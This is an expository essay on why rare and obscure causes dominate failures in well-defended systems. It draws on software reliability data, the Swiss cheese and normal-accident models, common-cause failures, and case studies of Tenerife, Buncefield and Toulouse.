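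The calculation is especially simple if each tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of bugs. The density of bugs at rate ε is then *k*/ε, where *k* is a constant for the program and has nothing to do with the *k* in the safety budget. Adding up all the contributions gives

∫ ε · (*k*/ε) · e^(−ε*t*) dε = *k*/*t*.

Ten times as much testing reduces a program's failure rate only tenfold, even though a single bug that causes a failure on average once every 1,000 hours has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000 hours of testing.

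By the same integral, bugs that each occur at a rate below ε account for a fraction 1 − e^(−ε*t*) of the failure rate that remains after *t* hours of testing. This fraction is one half when ε = 0.693/*t*, so after 10,000 hours of testing, half of the remaining failure rate comes from bugs that each show up less than once in about 14,400 hours.

About four-fifths of the remaining failure rate, however, comes from bugs that show up between once in 4,300 hours and once in 100,000 hours, and only about a tenth comes from rarer bugs. Testing leaves behind mainly the bugs that are a little too rare for it to catch, so they are obscure relative to the amount of testing.

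According to Brady and colleagues, rarely run code contributes as much to the failure rate as code that runs all the time, because it gets proportionally less testing. This resembles the safety budget, in which every funded path ends up with the same failure rate.

Test records from a real command and control system show the diminishing returns. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that by its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of test time and its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the test time had grown almost twelvefold, to 74,364 units, but the estimated mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054. This growth is even slower than the *k*/*t* law predicts, which Brady and colleagues' model allows early in testing, before the product of test time and failure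 rate reaches its maximum.

### Adams's data on IBM software

Edward Adams gathered the best-known evidence on whether large programs have bugs of every degree of rarity. He traced the failures that customers reported in nine widely used IBM products to the faults that caused them. A fault is a mistake in the program, and a failure is an occasion on which the program misbehaves. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, summarise his results by how often a fault caused a failure.

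| Average time between failures caused by one fault | Share of faults fixed | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years of use | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two classes of fault that surface least often account for 61.6 per cent of the faults but only 2.9 per cent of the failures a typical user would see. The two that surface most often account for 1.4 per cent of the faults and 53.7 per cent of the failures. Mills, Dyer and Linger pointed out in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (1987) that programmers could remove more than 60 per cent of the errors and reduce the failure rate by less than 3 per cent.

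The table describes the faults before IBM fixed them, like the plant before it had a barrier. A few common faults caused most of the failures at that stage, which is consistent with obscure causes dominating once the common ones are fixed. Fixing every fault in the five most common classes, about a fifth of all the faults, would stop roughly 93 per cent of the failures. The remaining failures would all come from faults that each show up about once in 500 years or more rarely.

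The data fit the *k*/ε pattern only partly. Each row covers the same ratio of rates, so an exact fit would put the same number of faults in every row. The two rows for the rarest faults have nearly equal numbers, but as the faults become more common, the number falls by about a third in the next row and by 43 to 60 per cent in each row after that. Brady and colleagues noted this change and still considered the agreement good.

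Some independent support comes from Siemens, where engineers found that the failure rates of faults in several older projects formed a geometric sequence. Each rate was a roughly constant fraction of the one before, which again spreads the faults evenly over the degrees of rarity. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (Wagner and Fischer, 2006) used this pattern to predict failures in five projects. The model performed consistently across all five, although some other model did better on each project.

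Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, estimates that even the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. A third of the faults in Adams's data were far rarer than that, and they caused less than 1 per cent of the failures. Ladkin treats that third of faults as a third of failures when he concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. If his limit is right, the faults beyond it make up nearly 99 per cent of those in Adams's table and caused about 46 per cent of the failures.

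*Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) reports where faults appeared in two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. Guarding would produce this pattern if testers had examined some modules thoroughly and neglected others. Fenton and Neil favoured that explanation but could not confirm it, because they had no data on how much testing each module received.

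### When the effect is weak or absent

Obscure paths cause most disasters only if the barrier on the obvious path works nearly all the time. With no barrier, the obvious path causes nearly all of them. Suppose the 99.9 per cent barrier at the chemical plant is out of service for one week a year. The obvious path then causes about 0.002 disasters a year, almost all of them during that week, and accounts for about half of all disasters. A common-cause failure, in which one event disables several barriers at once, can have the same result.

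The barrier also has to be specific to the obvious path for the remaining disasters to look strange. If the plant's owners instead installed something that stopped 99.9 per cent of all disasters, such as a strong containment building, the obvious path would still cause 98 per cent of the rest. Yet the plant would have a disaster only once in about 9,800 years, making it about twenty times safer than the plant whose rare disasters nearly all look strange. A record full of strange disasters is therefore a sign that the owners have dealt with the obvious danger, but it does not show that they have made the system as safe as they could.

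This effect also requires many alternative paths. In a small program with only a few bugs, Brady and colleagues expect the failure rate to fall exponentially as testers remove them, because few rarer bugs are left to cause failures.

Finally, the rates of the paths must stay roughly stable. If a change in the plant's operations makes one obscure path a thousand times more likely, that path will cause about a third of all disasters behind the 99.9 per cent barrier. The next disaster may have a single dominant cause that was negligible a year earlier. Past experience would give little warning because it reflects the old conditions.

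Testing has the same weakness. Brady and colleagues showed that testing removes only as many bugs as it must for the program to pass, so any bug the tests don't trigger remains until someone uses the program differently. In their experience, after one team had reached the point of diminishing returns on a program, another tester who took over often soon found several important bugs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict how reliable a program would be in another.

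The mathematics is similar for living things. Natural selection removes harmful mutations only to the extent that they matter in the current environment, so a change in the environment exposes others that selection had left in place. Brady and colleagues found that their formula agreed well with measurements of *E. coli* over 10,000 generations after such a change.

An attacker who learns which paths to disaster have barriers can deliberately choose one that has none. The rate of past accidents along that path is then a poor guide to how often it will lead to disaster in future.

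## How layered defences turn accidents into coincidences

The imaginary chemical plant had only one barrier against its obvious danger. Most hazardous systems have several, so that one can stop an accident when another has failed. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it prevents a great many accidents. When one still happens, even from a danger everyone knew about, every barrier must have failed, so any account of the accident will contain several failures that happened to coincide.

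### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known model of layered defences is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which Barnett (2005) describes in *Searching for the Root Causes of Maritime Casualties*. Each barrier is like a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. When a danger passes through a hole in one slice, the next usually stops it. Sometimes only the last slice stops it, which is a near miss. Very occasionally the holes in all the slices line up, and there is an accident.

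Suppose a danger arises a million times at a plant with three barriers, each of which fails 1 time in 100, independently of the others. On average, all three barriers hold about 970,000 times, exactly one fails about 29,400 times, exactly two fail about 300 times, and all three fail together once. Investigators of that one accident will find three failures, and they can truthfully say that it would not have happened if any one barrier had held.

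They would reach the same conclusion about every accident at the plant, because an event with fewer than three failures does no harm. The plant's design therefore guarantees that every accident involves a combination of failures, so the combination is not evidence that the danger was obscure or that the plant was unlucky.

The same figures help explain why accidents surprise the people who work there. For each accident, a barrier fails nearly 30,000 times without causing harm. They learn from experience that a failed barrier is harmless, which is nearly always true.

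### Failures that wait

Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone directly involved, such as a ship's officer who misreads a chart. A latent condition is a weakness that goes unnoticed in a system until other events make it matter. Macrae's example in *Human factors at sea* is a poor training programme, which can leave a gap in a ship's defences long before anyone on board makes a mistake. According to a history of the field by Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues (2017), *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha*, Reason compared such weaknesses in 1987 to pathogens that live in a body without making it ill.

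Latent conditions make coincidences much more likely because a fault that lasts for months can overlap with a failure that starts later. Suppose an alarm breaks once every ten years on average. If staff notice immediately and repair it within a day, it is out of action for about 0.03 per cent of the time. If nobody notices until the next yearly inspection, it stays broken for about six months on average, or 5 per cent of the time. The alarm is then about 180 times as likely to be broken when an emergency occurs, even though it breaks no more often.

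Adding barriers can make this problem worse. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen warned in 1988 that when several barriers protect a system, operators may not see that one has failed, because the others prevent any consequences. An accident can be partly under way for months without anyone knowing. Swuste and colleagues note that this became known as the "fallacy of defence in depth".

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995 after a failure of this kind. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda with 1,509 passengers, its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal, probably because of a loose cable. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind or current, and the autopilot could not detect the change. The ship sailed on for 34 hours and was 17 miles off course when it grounded. According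 to Barnett, the officers on successive watches could have found the error by looking for buoys or using the radar. They trusted the GPS instead, so several apparently separate checks all depended on the same receiver.

### Incubation and drift

The sociologist Barry Turner used official reports on British disasters to study how such weaknesses accumulate. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he called the period before a disaster its incubation period. It begins when people's beliefs about a danger, and the rules based on them, are roughly adequate. Events that contradict those beliefs then build up, but people overlook or misinterpret them. The period ends with an event that nobody can explain away.

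One of Turner's cases was a collision at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968. A road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer was crossing a railway line at a new type of automatic crossing, which gave road users 24 seconds' warning of a train. The transporter needed about a minute to cross. An express train hit it, killing 11 people. Nobody in the convoy had telephoned the signalman first, although a notice required drivers of slow loads to do so. The train and the transformer arriving together was less of a coincidence than it may seem, because any transporter that slow ran a considerable risk at such a crossing on a main line if its crew did not telephone.

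In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen suggested why defences tend to weaken. The paper describes work as taking place inside three boundaries, which mark bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures move it towards the limit of safe operation. Because defences overlap, someone who neglects one usually sees no ill effect. How dangerous a shortcut is may depend on shortcuts other people have taken elsewhere.

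If each of three barriers goes from failing once in 100 demands to failing once in 20, all three fail together 125 times as often, even if they remain independent. Each person involved might see only that a minor problem had become somewhat more common.

Macrae found conditions that fit this account in a study of Australian shipping accidents. Harbour pilots who knew their channels well and were often short of time worked from superficial passage plans. They were not deliberately gambling, and the habit rarely had bad results. Australian investigators examined only 41 groundings between 1991 and 2001, while pilots at a busy port can make that many passages in a week.

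Drift describes pressures, and it is hard to test. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find some standard that had slipped, but organisations that slipped just as far without an accident seldom receive the same scrutiny.

### Normal accidents

In the Swiss cheese model, each failure can be well understood. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more interested in accidents whose parts interact in ways that nobody understands at the time. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

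That accident began when a water pump failed. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit and a relief valve opened, as intended, but then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators concluded that it was shut. More than 100 alarms were sounding, and the operators struggled to tell which mattered. Part of the reactor core melted. Swuste and colleagues note that safety analysts had not identified this combination of conditions in advance.

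Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, in which parts of a system can affect each other outside the planned sequence of operations, for example because they share a power supply, stand close together or form an unintended feedback loop. Operators often have only indirect information about what is happening, and in some chemical and nuclear processes even the designers' understanding is limited. The other property is tight coupling, which means the system has little slack. Steps must follow in a fixed order, delays are impossible, and a fault spreads before anyone can work out what it is. A complex but loosely coupled system may behave strangely, but people have time to recover.

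Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are very rare. Extra barriers may not prevent them, because each one adds parts and connections that can interact with the rest of the system.

The interactions are hard to foresee partly because there are so many. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million sets of three. Almost all are harmless, but no team could study each one. Some interactions also involve physical effects that analysts do not know about or connections that appear on no drawing, so listing more components would not reveal them. Before the Concorde crash, a list of components would have included the tyre and the fuel tank, but it would not have shown that a heavy piece of rubber hitting a full tank could make it burst outwards.

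Perrow's theory explains why some disasters sound unfamiliar as well as improbable, but it is much less useful for deciding which unfamiliar scenario to worry about. Swuste and colleagues conclude that the accident theories of the 1980s could explain disasters but could not predict the probabilities or scenarios of future ones. Macrae warns that models built on concepts such as "complexity" and "coupling" can be too abstract to guide practical decisions. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents.

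### When barriers fail together

The estimate of one accident in a million demands is valid only if the three barriers fail independently, but barriers often have common-cause failures. For example, a flood can disable both a pump and its backup, and one badly trained technician can misadjust every valve in a row.

The simplest way to include such failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. Let *Q* be the probability that a barrier fails on demand, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables all the barriers at once. For three identical barriers,

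P(all three fail) ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)³.

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that three separate failures coincide. If each barrier fails once in 100 demands and all failures are independent, β is zero and the probability that all three fail together is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, while the second is only about 0.0000007. The barriers then fail together about once in a thousand demands, a thousand times as often as when all failures are independent.

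Even a very small β can matter. If one failure in 10,000 is shared, all three barriers are about twice as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent. If a tenth of failures are shared, a fourth barrier of the same kind barely helps, because whatever disables the first three disables it too. If all four were independent, adding the fourth would reduce the risk a hundredfold.

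Shared failures also mean that when one barrier fails, people have more reason to suspect the others. If the three barriers are independent and one fails, the chance that the other two have also failed is one in 10,000. If a tenth of failures are shared by all three, the chance is about one in ten.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every barrier or none. Often a shared condition only makes each failure more likely. Suppose that on one day in twenty, conditions are so bad that each barrier fails once in ten demands, and that on other days it fails about once in 190. Each barrier still fails once in 100 demands on average, but all three now fail together about once in 20,000 demands. That is fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and 99.7 per cent of those accidents happen on bad days. An engineer who knew only the average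 failure rates would call such an accident a fantastic coincidence, but would be much less surprised on learning that conditions were bad that day.

### The Tenerife collision

The deadliest accident in aviation history happened in the Canary Islands on 27 March 1977. That day, a bomb exploded in the passenger terminal at Las Palmas, and the authorities closed the airport because of a warning about a second bomb. Many flights were diverted to the smaller Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, including two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am. Later that afternoon, in low cloud, the KLM aircraft began its take-off while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing on the same runway. The collision killed 583 people.

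The Spanish investigators named the KLM captain's conduct as the fundamental cause of the Tenerife crash. According to the *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978), he took off without clearance, disobeyed an instruction to stand by, and did not stop when he heard that the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. When the flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left, the captain emphatically said it had.

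Many other conditions contributed. The table draws on the Spanish conclusions and on Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979), which reproduces an edited translation of the investigation.

| Condition | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Two 747s were at Los Rodeos | The diversion, since both were bound for Las Palmas |
| Neither could use the parallel taxiway in the normal way | The diversion, which had filled the parking area |
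| Both were taxiing on the runway at the same time | The crowded parking area |
| The Pan Am aircraft had to leave after the KLM aircraft | The KLM aircraft was parked in its way |
| The KLM crew were close to their limit on working hours | The delay, together with a strict new Dutch rule |
| The KLM aircraft stayed to take on 55,500 litres of fuel | Probably the captain's wish to avoid a queue at Las Palmas after the diversion |
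| Low cloud covered the runway | The local weather |
| The runway's centreline lights were out of service | A separate fault |
| The Pan Am aircraft passed the exit the controller had specified | Poor visibility, and possibly doubt about which exit the controller meant |
| The KLM co-pilot said "We are now at take-off" | Loose radio language |
| Two radio messages overlapped | Both senders were responding to the co-pilot's words |
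| The KLM crew did not press their doubts | Probably the captain's standing in the company |

The first six conditions all followed at least partly from the diversion. Once the flights had been diverted, a crowded airport and delayed crews were close to certain. Estimating the six probabilities separately and multiplying them would give a number that is far too small, because it would in effect count the improbability of the bomb six times.

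The cloud was unrelated to the bomb, but it weakened several barriers at once. The controllers could not see either aircraft on the runway, the two crews could not see each other until seconds before the impact, and the Pan Am crew had trouble finding their exit. CIAIAC's *Accidente ocurrido el 27 de marzo de 1977*, the official Spanish report, records runway visibility of two to three kilometres at 16:50 and only 300 metres at 17:02. The collision came less than five minutes later, and by 17:10 visibility had risen to a kilometre. The timing was unlucky, but the airport was known for such sudden changes.

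Even the overlapping radio messages were less of a coincidence than they seem, because the controller and the Pan Am crew were both responding to the same ambiguous sentence. As the KLM aircraft began to roll, its co-pilot finished reading back the route clearance with the words "We are now at take-off". The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, and replied "OK", then, about two seconds later, "Stand by for take-off, I will call you". At the same moment, the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway, to make their position clear. The two transmissions produced a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit for about three seconds.

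The last barrier failed for a reason other than the noise. The KLM crew could hear the next exchange, in which the Pan Am crew promised to report when they were clear of the runway. The flight engineer realised that Pan Am might still be on the runway and questioned the captain about 13 seconds before the collision. But the captain was KLM's chief flying instructor, and neither the engineer nor the co-pilot objected further. The co-pilot had only 95 hours on the 747, and the captain had certified him to fly it.

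One of the barriers, the Dutch limits on working hours, may have added to the danger. The limits were meant to keep tired crews from flying. Until December 1976, captains could extend them at their own discretion, but under the new rule they could be prosecuted for exceeding them. The limits had also become too complicated to calculate in the cockpit. The FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a review of the accident's lessons, treats the resulting pressure on the captain as an unintended effect of a safety rule.

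The Spanish report lists the bomb as a contributing event but not a direct factor. That makes sense for explaining what went wrong in the cockpit, but any estimate of how likely the whole combination was has to include the diversion it caused. The diversion made a collision far more likely than on a normal day, though still unlikely. Three other aircraft that had parked beside the 747s left without incident.

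It remains hard to explain why such an experienced captain took off without clearance. The investigators suggested haste and stress, and noted that instructors often practise in simulators where nobody issues a take-off clearance. According to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*, the Dutch authorities thought the Spanish report one-sided. Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, gives more weight in its probable cause to a misunderstanding that left the crew absolutely convinced they had clearance.

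A safety analyst in 1976 could hardly have predicted the bomb, the fuel stop and the three seconds of noise. But the collision did not depend on all of them. Only a few conditions are needed for the broader scenario, in which one aircraft takes off in poor visibility while another is on the runway. Many things besides a bomb can crowd an airport.

### Counting causes in accidents at sea

Tenerife is an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how complicated accidents usually are. In *Accidents at sea. Multiple causes and impossible consequences*, Wagenaar and Groeneweg (1987) studied 100 shipping accidents. Using the findings of Dutch official inquiries, they diagrammed each accident, linking every event to the earlier events it had required. Anita Rothblum of the US Coast Guard summarised their counts in *Human Error and Marine Safety*. Each accident had between 7 and 58 causes, with a median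 of 23. Human error contributed to 96 of the 100 accidents, and 93 involved more than one error, usually by two or more people.

Wagenaar and Groeneweg called accidents the consequences of "highly complex coincidences". They found that people could not have recognised their errors before the accident. An officer might know only part of the situation, and an action that was reasonable given that part became a mistake only when combined with what others had done. They concluded that general campaigns to increase motivation or safety awareness would not solve the problem, because people cannot take extra care over an action that seems normal. The "impossible consequences" of their title are accidents that the people involved did not believe could happen.

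Accidents look much simpler in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, by Johnson and Holloway. They collected 22 American and 160 Canadian reports from 1996 to 2006, and two analysts classified the causes independently. In the American reports, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), they found an average of about 1.75 probable causes and 1.65 contributory factors per accident. The total of 3.4 is about a seventh of the Dutch median.

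American accidents probably looked seven times simpler partly because the two studies counted causes differently. Wagenaar and Groeneweg traced everything an accident had required, while Johnson and Holloway counted only what the NTSB named in its formal statement of causes. One such statement criticised three organisations for failing to "assess, manage, or mitigate" the risk of ships hitting waterfront buildings, and Johnson and Holloway point out that this could be counted as three factors or as nine. A long list of causes may therefore reflect a thorough investigation more than an unusual accident.

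A list of 23 causes does not show that an accident was improbable, because the Dutch diagrams show that some causes led to others. Neither study examined uneventful voyages, so neither could show how often the same conditions occur without causing an accident.

Other evidence qualifies the finding that errors were unrecognisable. In Macrae's sample, about 82 per cent of the planning failures behind groundings broke the rule that a pilot must prepare a detailed plan. Barnett cites a study of 173 Japanese accident records on the management of ships' engines, which attributed as many as 45 per cent to violations on board. An inspector could have recognised such violations beforehand, even if the crews had stopped noticing them. Both findings can hold if people break rules out of habit. *Risk evaluation and the causes of accidents*, a review of research on driving, dangerous products and accidents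 at sea, concludes that most accidents result from routine behaviour, in which people run risks without considering them.

Accidents that look unique can also have much in common. Macrae analysed 15 groundings and 15 collisions, chosen at random from Australian reports published between 1995 and 2000. No single factor was enough to cause a grounding. But in 53 per cent of the groundings, a poor plan combined with one or two of three other problems was enough: a mistake about the ship's position or heading, poor communication, or weak support within the bridge team. All the groundings happened in channels near ports, where little besides the crew's vigilance protected the ship, so two or three failures could put it aground. Most of the collisions were between a trawler and a much larger cargo ship. Typically, one crew failed to notice the other vessel or misjudged its speed, the trawler's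 crew had planned their watch badly, and the cargo ship's crew had planned to pass too close.

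## How hazard analysis screens out the scenario that happens

At a chemical plant or fuel depot, deciding which dangers to guard against starts with hazard identification. Analysts list the ways the site could cause serious harm, discard those they do not find credible, and plan barriers and emergency measures only for the rest. The European Union's Seveso Directives, named after an Italian chemical accident, require operators of large sites to record this work in a safety report.

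Many analysts use a bow-tie diagram, which has a critical event at its centre, such as petrol escaping from a tank. Possible causes branch out on one side and possible consequences on the other. Analysts mark barriers along these branches. If they leave out a consequence, they have no branch on which to mark a barrier against it.

Judgments of plausibility can remove a scenario at any stage. It may not occur to anyone, or someone may raise it and colleagues may find it too unlikely to list. Even a listed scenario may have little influence, because planners often prepare for a single "worst credible scenario", the most severe one they consider realistic enough to plan for.

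A barrier meant for another danger may still stop a scenario that analysts have dropped. But nobody designs or tests it for that purpose, and it may even make the scenario worse.

### The Buncefield explosion

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck while petrol kept flowing in at about 550,000 litres an hour. Supervisors relied on the gauge's three alarms to warn them when the tank was nearly full, but the stuck reading was too low to set off any of the alarms.

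An independent switch near the top of the tank should then have sounded another alarm and closed the valves. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractors who installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and did not fit it, so the switch did not work. At about 05:37, petrol began to spill from vents in the roof.

The petrol broke into droplets as it fell, and some of it evaporated. With no wind to disperse it, the vapour spread along the ground in a cloud about 360 metres across. Passers-by and tanker drivers noticed the cloud and told staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the pump for firefighting water, and the cloud exploded almost immediately. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The fire spread to over 20 tanks and burned for five days. More than 40 people were injured but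 nobody died, probably in part because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

This account comes mainly from *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites. The disaster affected more than 2,000 homes and 600 businesses, according to *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025), a statement by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

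Everyone had foreseen that the tank could overfill. It had two barriers against this, a gauge and a switch, and both had failed before. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and in 2004 the tank had stayed in use for nearly three months after staff learned that its previous switch was not working. But planners had ruled out the way the escaped petrol would behave.

### A pool fire as the worst credible scenario

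Safety planning at depots like Buncefield assumed that escaped fuel would collect in a pool and burn inside the bund, the wall around a tank. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board said in its initial 2006 report that the Health and Safety Executive had used a major pool fire as the "worst credible scenario" when advising on building near the site. Planners had not considered a huge vapour cloud from the storage tanks "sufficiently credible". Regulators and operators had considered a cloud forming where road tankers load, but judged that a large pool fire would be more dangerous to people outside the site.

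Experts then expected such explosions to be much weaker, which helps explain this ranking. A method in use at the time would have predicted a pressure of 20 to 50 millibars in the nearby car parks, enough to damage ceilings and shatter windows. The Board's best estimate of the actual pressure was 700 to 1,000 millibars, enough to demolish brick walls. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that nobody could reasonably have anticipated such a severe explosion from what was known then. Even an analyst who had included the cloud would therefore probably have underestimated the explosion.

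Planning for a pool fire left gaps in the defences, because bunds and drains catch liquid but vapour flows over them. Some fire precautions made matters worse. A plate on top of the tank, meant to direct cooling water onto its sides during a fire, helped to break the overflowing petrol into droplets. The pumphouse for firefighting water stood just downhill from the bund, in the path of the vapour. The COMAH Competent Authority thought that a spark from the pump had probably ignited the cloud, although an expert group had earlier favoured a nearby generator cabin. In either case, the loss of the pumphouse disabled the site's firefighting system.

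The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board at first accepted the view, common among British experts, that the explosion was unprecedented. Its chairman, Lord Newton, acknowledged in the Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007) that other cases soon came to light. The initial report lists seven, from 1962 to 1999. Four of them began with an overfilled petrol tank, as Buncefield did: Newark in New Jersey (1983), Naples (1985), Jacksonville in Florida (1993) and Laem Chabang in Thailand (1999). All seven happened in little or no wind. At Newark, the source of ignition was 300 metres away.

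The Board warned that the resemblance might be superficial. Flames speed up when they pass obstacles such as dense pipework, which produces higher pressures, and Buncefield seemed to have few such obstacles. Naples and two of the other sites were probably more cluttered, and nobody appeared to have investigated the earlier explosions thoroughly. An analyst who searched the records in 2004 could have learned that an overfilled tank can produce a large cloud that explodes, but would have found little on how much damage to expect in the open. *A review of very large vapour cloud explosions* (2017) later found that all the very large petrol clouds it covered had exploded violently instead of burning off as flash fires.

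### The Toulouse explosion

On 21 September 2001, an explosion at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France, destroyed a warehouse holding about 400 tons of ammonium nitrate products that had failed quality standards. According to Dechy and Mouilleau's *Damages of the Toulouse disaster* (2004), the explosion was equivalent to 20 to 40 tons of TNT, killed 30 people and injured up to 2,242. Lawyers and experts disputed the explosion's direct cause through three trials.

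Analysts had examined dozens of scenarios at the factory in several safety studies since 1982, the latest in 2001, according to ARIA, a French government database of accidents. Yet the worst scenario in the safety report was a fire in the ammonium nitrate store, as Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013) note in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*. Specialists knew that the material could explode, since it had caused severe explosions at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and at Texas City and Brest in 1947. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, points out that regulations did not cover the storage of substandard ammonium nitrate, which may have given analysts less reason to look closely at the warehouse.

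### Atypical accident scenarios

Both disasters are what Paltrinieri and colleagues call atypical accident scenarios, which depart from what people expect to go wrong or from the worst case they plan for. As a result, analysts using standard hazard identification methods regularly miss these scenarios, or deliberately omit them without adequately and transparently assessing the risk.

Analysts can miss a scenario entirely, or they can omit it by finding it and then rejecting it for poor reasons. A wider search may find missed scenarios, but it will not prevent omissions. To guard against those, analysts need to record their reasons so that others can challenge them. The tank cloud at Buncefield seems to have been rejected, though the phrase "not sufficiently credible" does not show whether anyone had studied it in detail. Dropping a scenario after an adequate and open assessment does not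 count as omission, even if the scenario later happens.

Paltrinieri and colleagues also distinguish atypical scenarios by what analysts could have known. "Unknown knowns" have already happened somewhere, or appear in studies, but analysts are unaware of them. "Unknown unknowns" have left no available record. Buncefield and Toulouse both had precedents, so they looked far-fetched partly because planners had left them out, and not only because they were rare.

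### Searching for the missing scenarios

*DyPASI Methodology* (Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) describes the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification (DyPASI), a method for finding unknown knowns. Analysts begin with an ordinary bow-tie diagram. They then search accident databases and research papers for hazards that the diagram lacks, using terms for the site, process, equipment and substance. To decide which results need action, they judge how relevant each one is and rate its severity on a five-level scale, from near miss to disaster. They turn each scenario they keep into a chain of causes and consequences and add it to the diagram. Finally, they mark each barrier green if it worked in past events, orange if it failed at least once, or red if it is new and might work better.

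For petrol tanks at an oil depot, the search produced these results.

| Type of event | Records found | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour cloud explosion | 10 | Disaster |
| Natural event, such as an earthquake or flood | 6 | Disaster |
| Malicious act | 6 | Accident |
| Fire, tank fire or other explosion | 30 | Incident |
| Rupture, leak, spill or overfilling | 27 | Mishap |

Vapour cloud explosions account for only 10 of the 79 records, but they rank first because the analysts ordered accident types mainly by severity. The search also found the seven precedents that the Buncefield inquiry listed. For Toulouse, it found the earlier accidents at Oppau, Texas City and Brest, and a 1954 case on a cargo ship in the Red Sea. The new diagram for fertiliser storage included routes to detonation that conventional diagrams lacked.

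However, the researchers already knew which accidents they were trying to anticipate. Their list of events similar to Buncefield includes explosions in Puerto Rico and at Jaipur in India, both four years later. The "disaster" rating for natural events comes from the tsunami that destroyed storage tanks at a Japanese refinery in 2011. An analyst in 2004 would have had less evidence, and would have had to judge which old accidents were relevant without knowing what came next. Even after the explosion at Buncefield, the inquiry doubted that some of the precedents were relevant.

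DyPASI's developers paired it with an existing method that monitors warning signs, such as how many past accidents a site's safety review takes into account. In *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues (2012) concluded that this method would probably have prevented the Buncefield accident, because its indicators matched the causes. They conceded that knowledge of past events would inevitably affect how the method was applied to a depot like Buncefield, and they had added some of the indicators after comparing their first list with the causes.

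The researchers also applied DyPASI to newer technologies, where they could not look up the accident they wanted to find. For pipelines that carry captured carbon dioxide, they added a slow leak in which the heavy gas collects near the ground and poisons people, whereas analysts might otherwise consider only a high-pressure jet. This use of the method is closer to a real prediction, but it does not show how often such predictions come true. In a stronger test, analysts could work only from records up to a certain date, and researchers could then count the later accidents the analysts anticipated and the scenarios they added that never happened.

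### Why "credible" is the wrong test

Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, argues that even people who know a system well are poor judges of which faults are credible. *Murphy Was an Optimist* (Driscoll, 2010) notes that designers of safety-critical systems often promise to tolerate all "credible" faults, while their requirements may allow only one failure in a billion hours. In slides with the same title, Driscoll estimates that a typical designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. Manufacturers never see most failed units again, and engineers seldom publish reports of rare faults. When designers call a fault impossible, they mean that they have not seen it in those few thousand hours.

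Suppose a requirement allows a fault once in a billion hours, but the fault occurs on average once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often. A designer with 5,000 hours of experience still has about a 95 per cent chance of never having seen it. It would take 200,000 such designers to accumulate a billion hours of experience. Experience can help identify common faults, but it cannot distinguish a fault that meets the requirement from one that is thousands of times too frequent.

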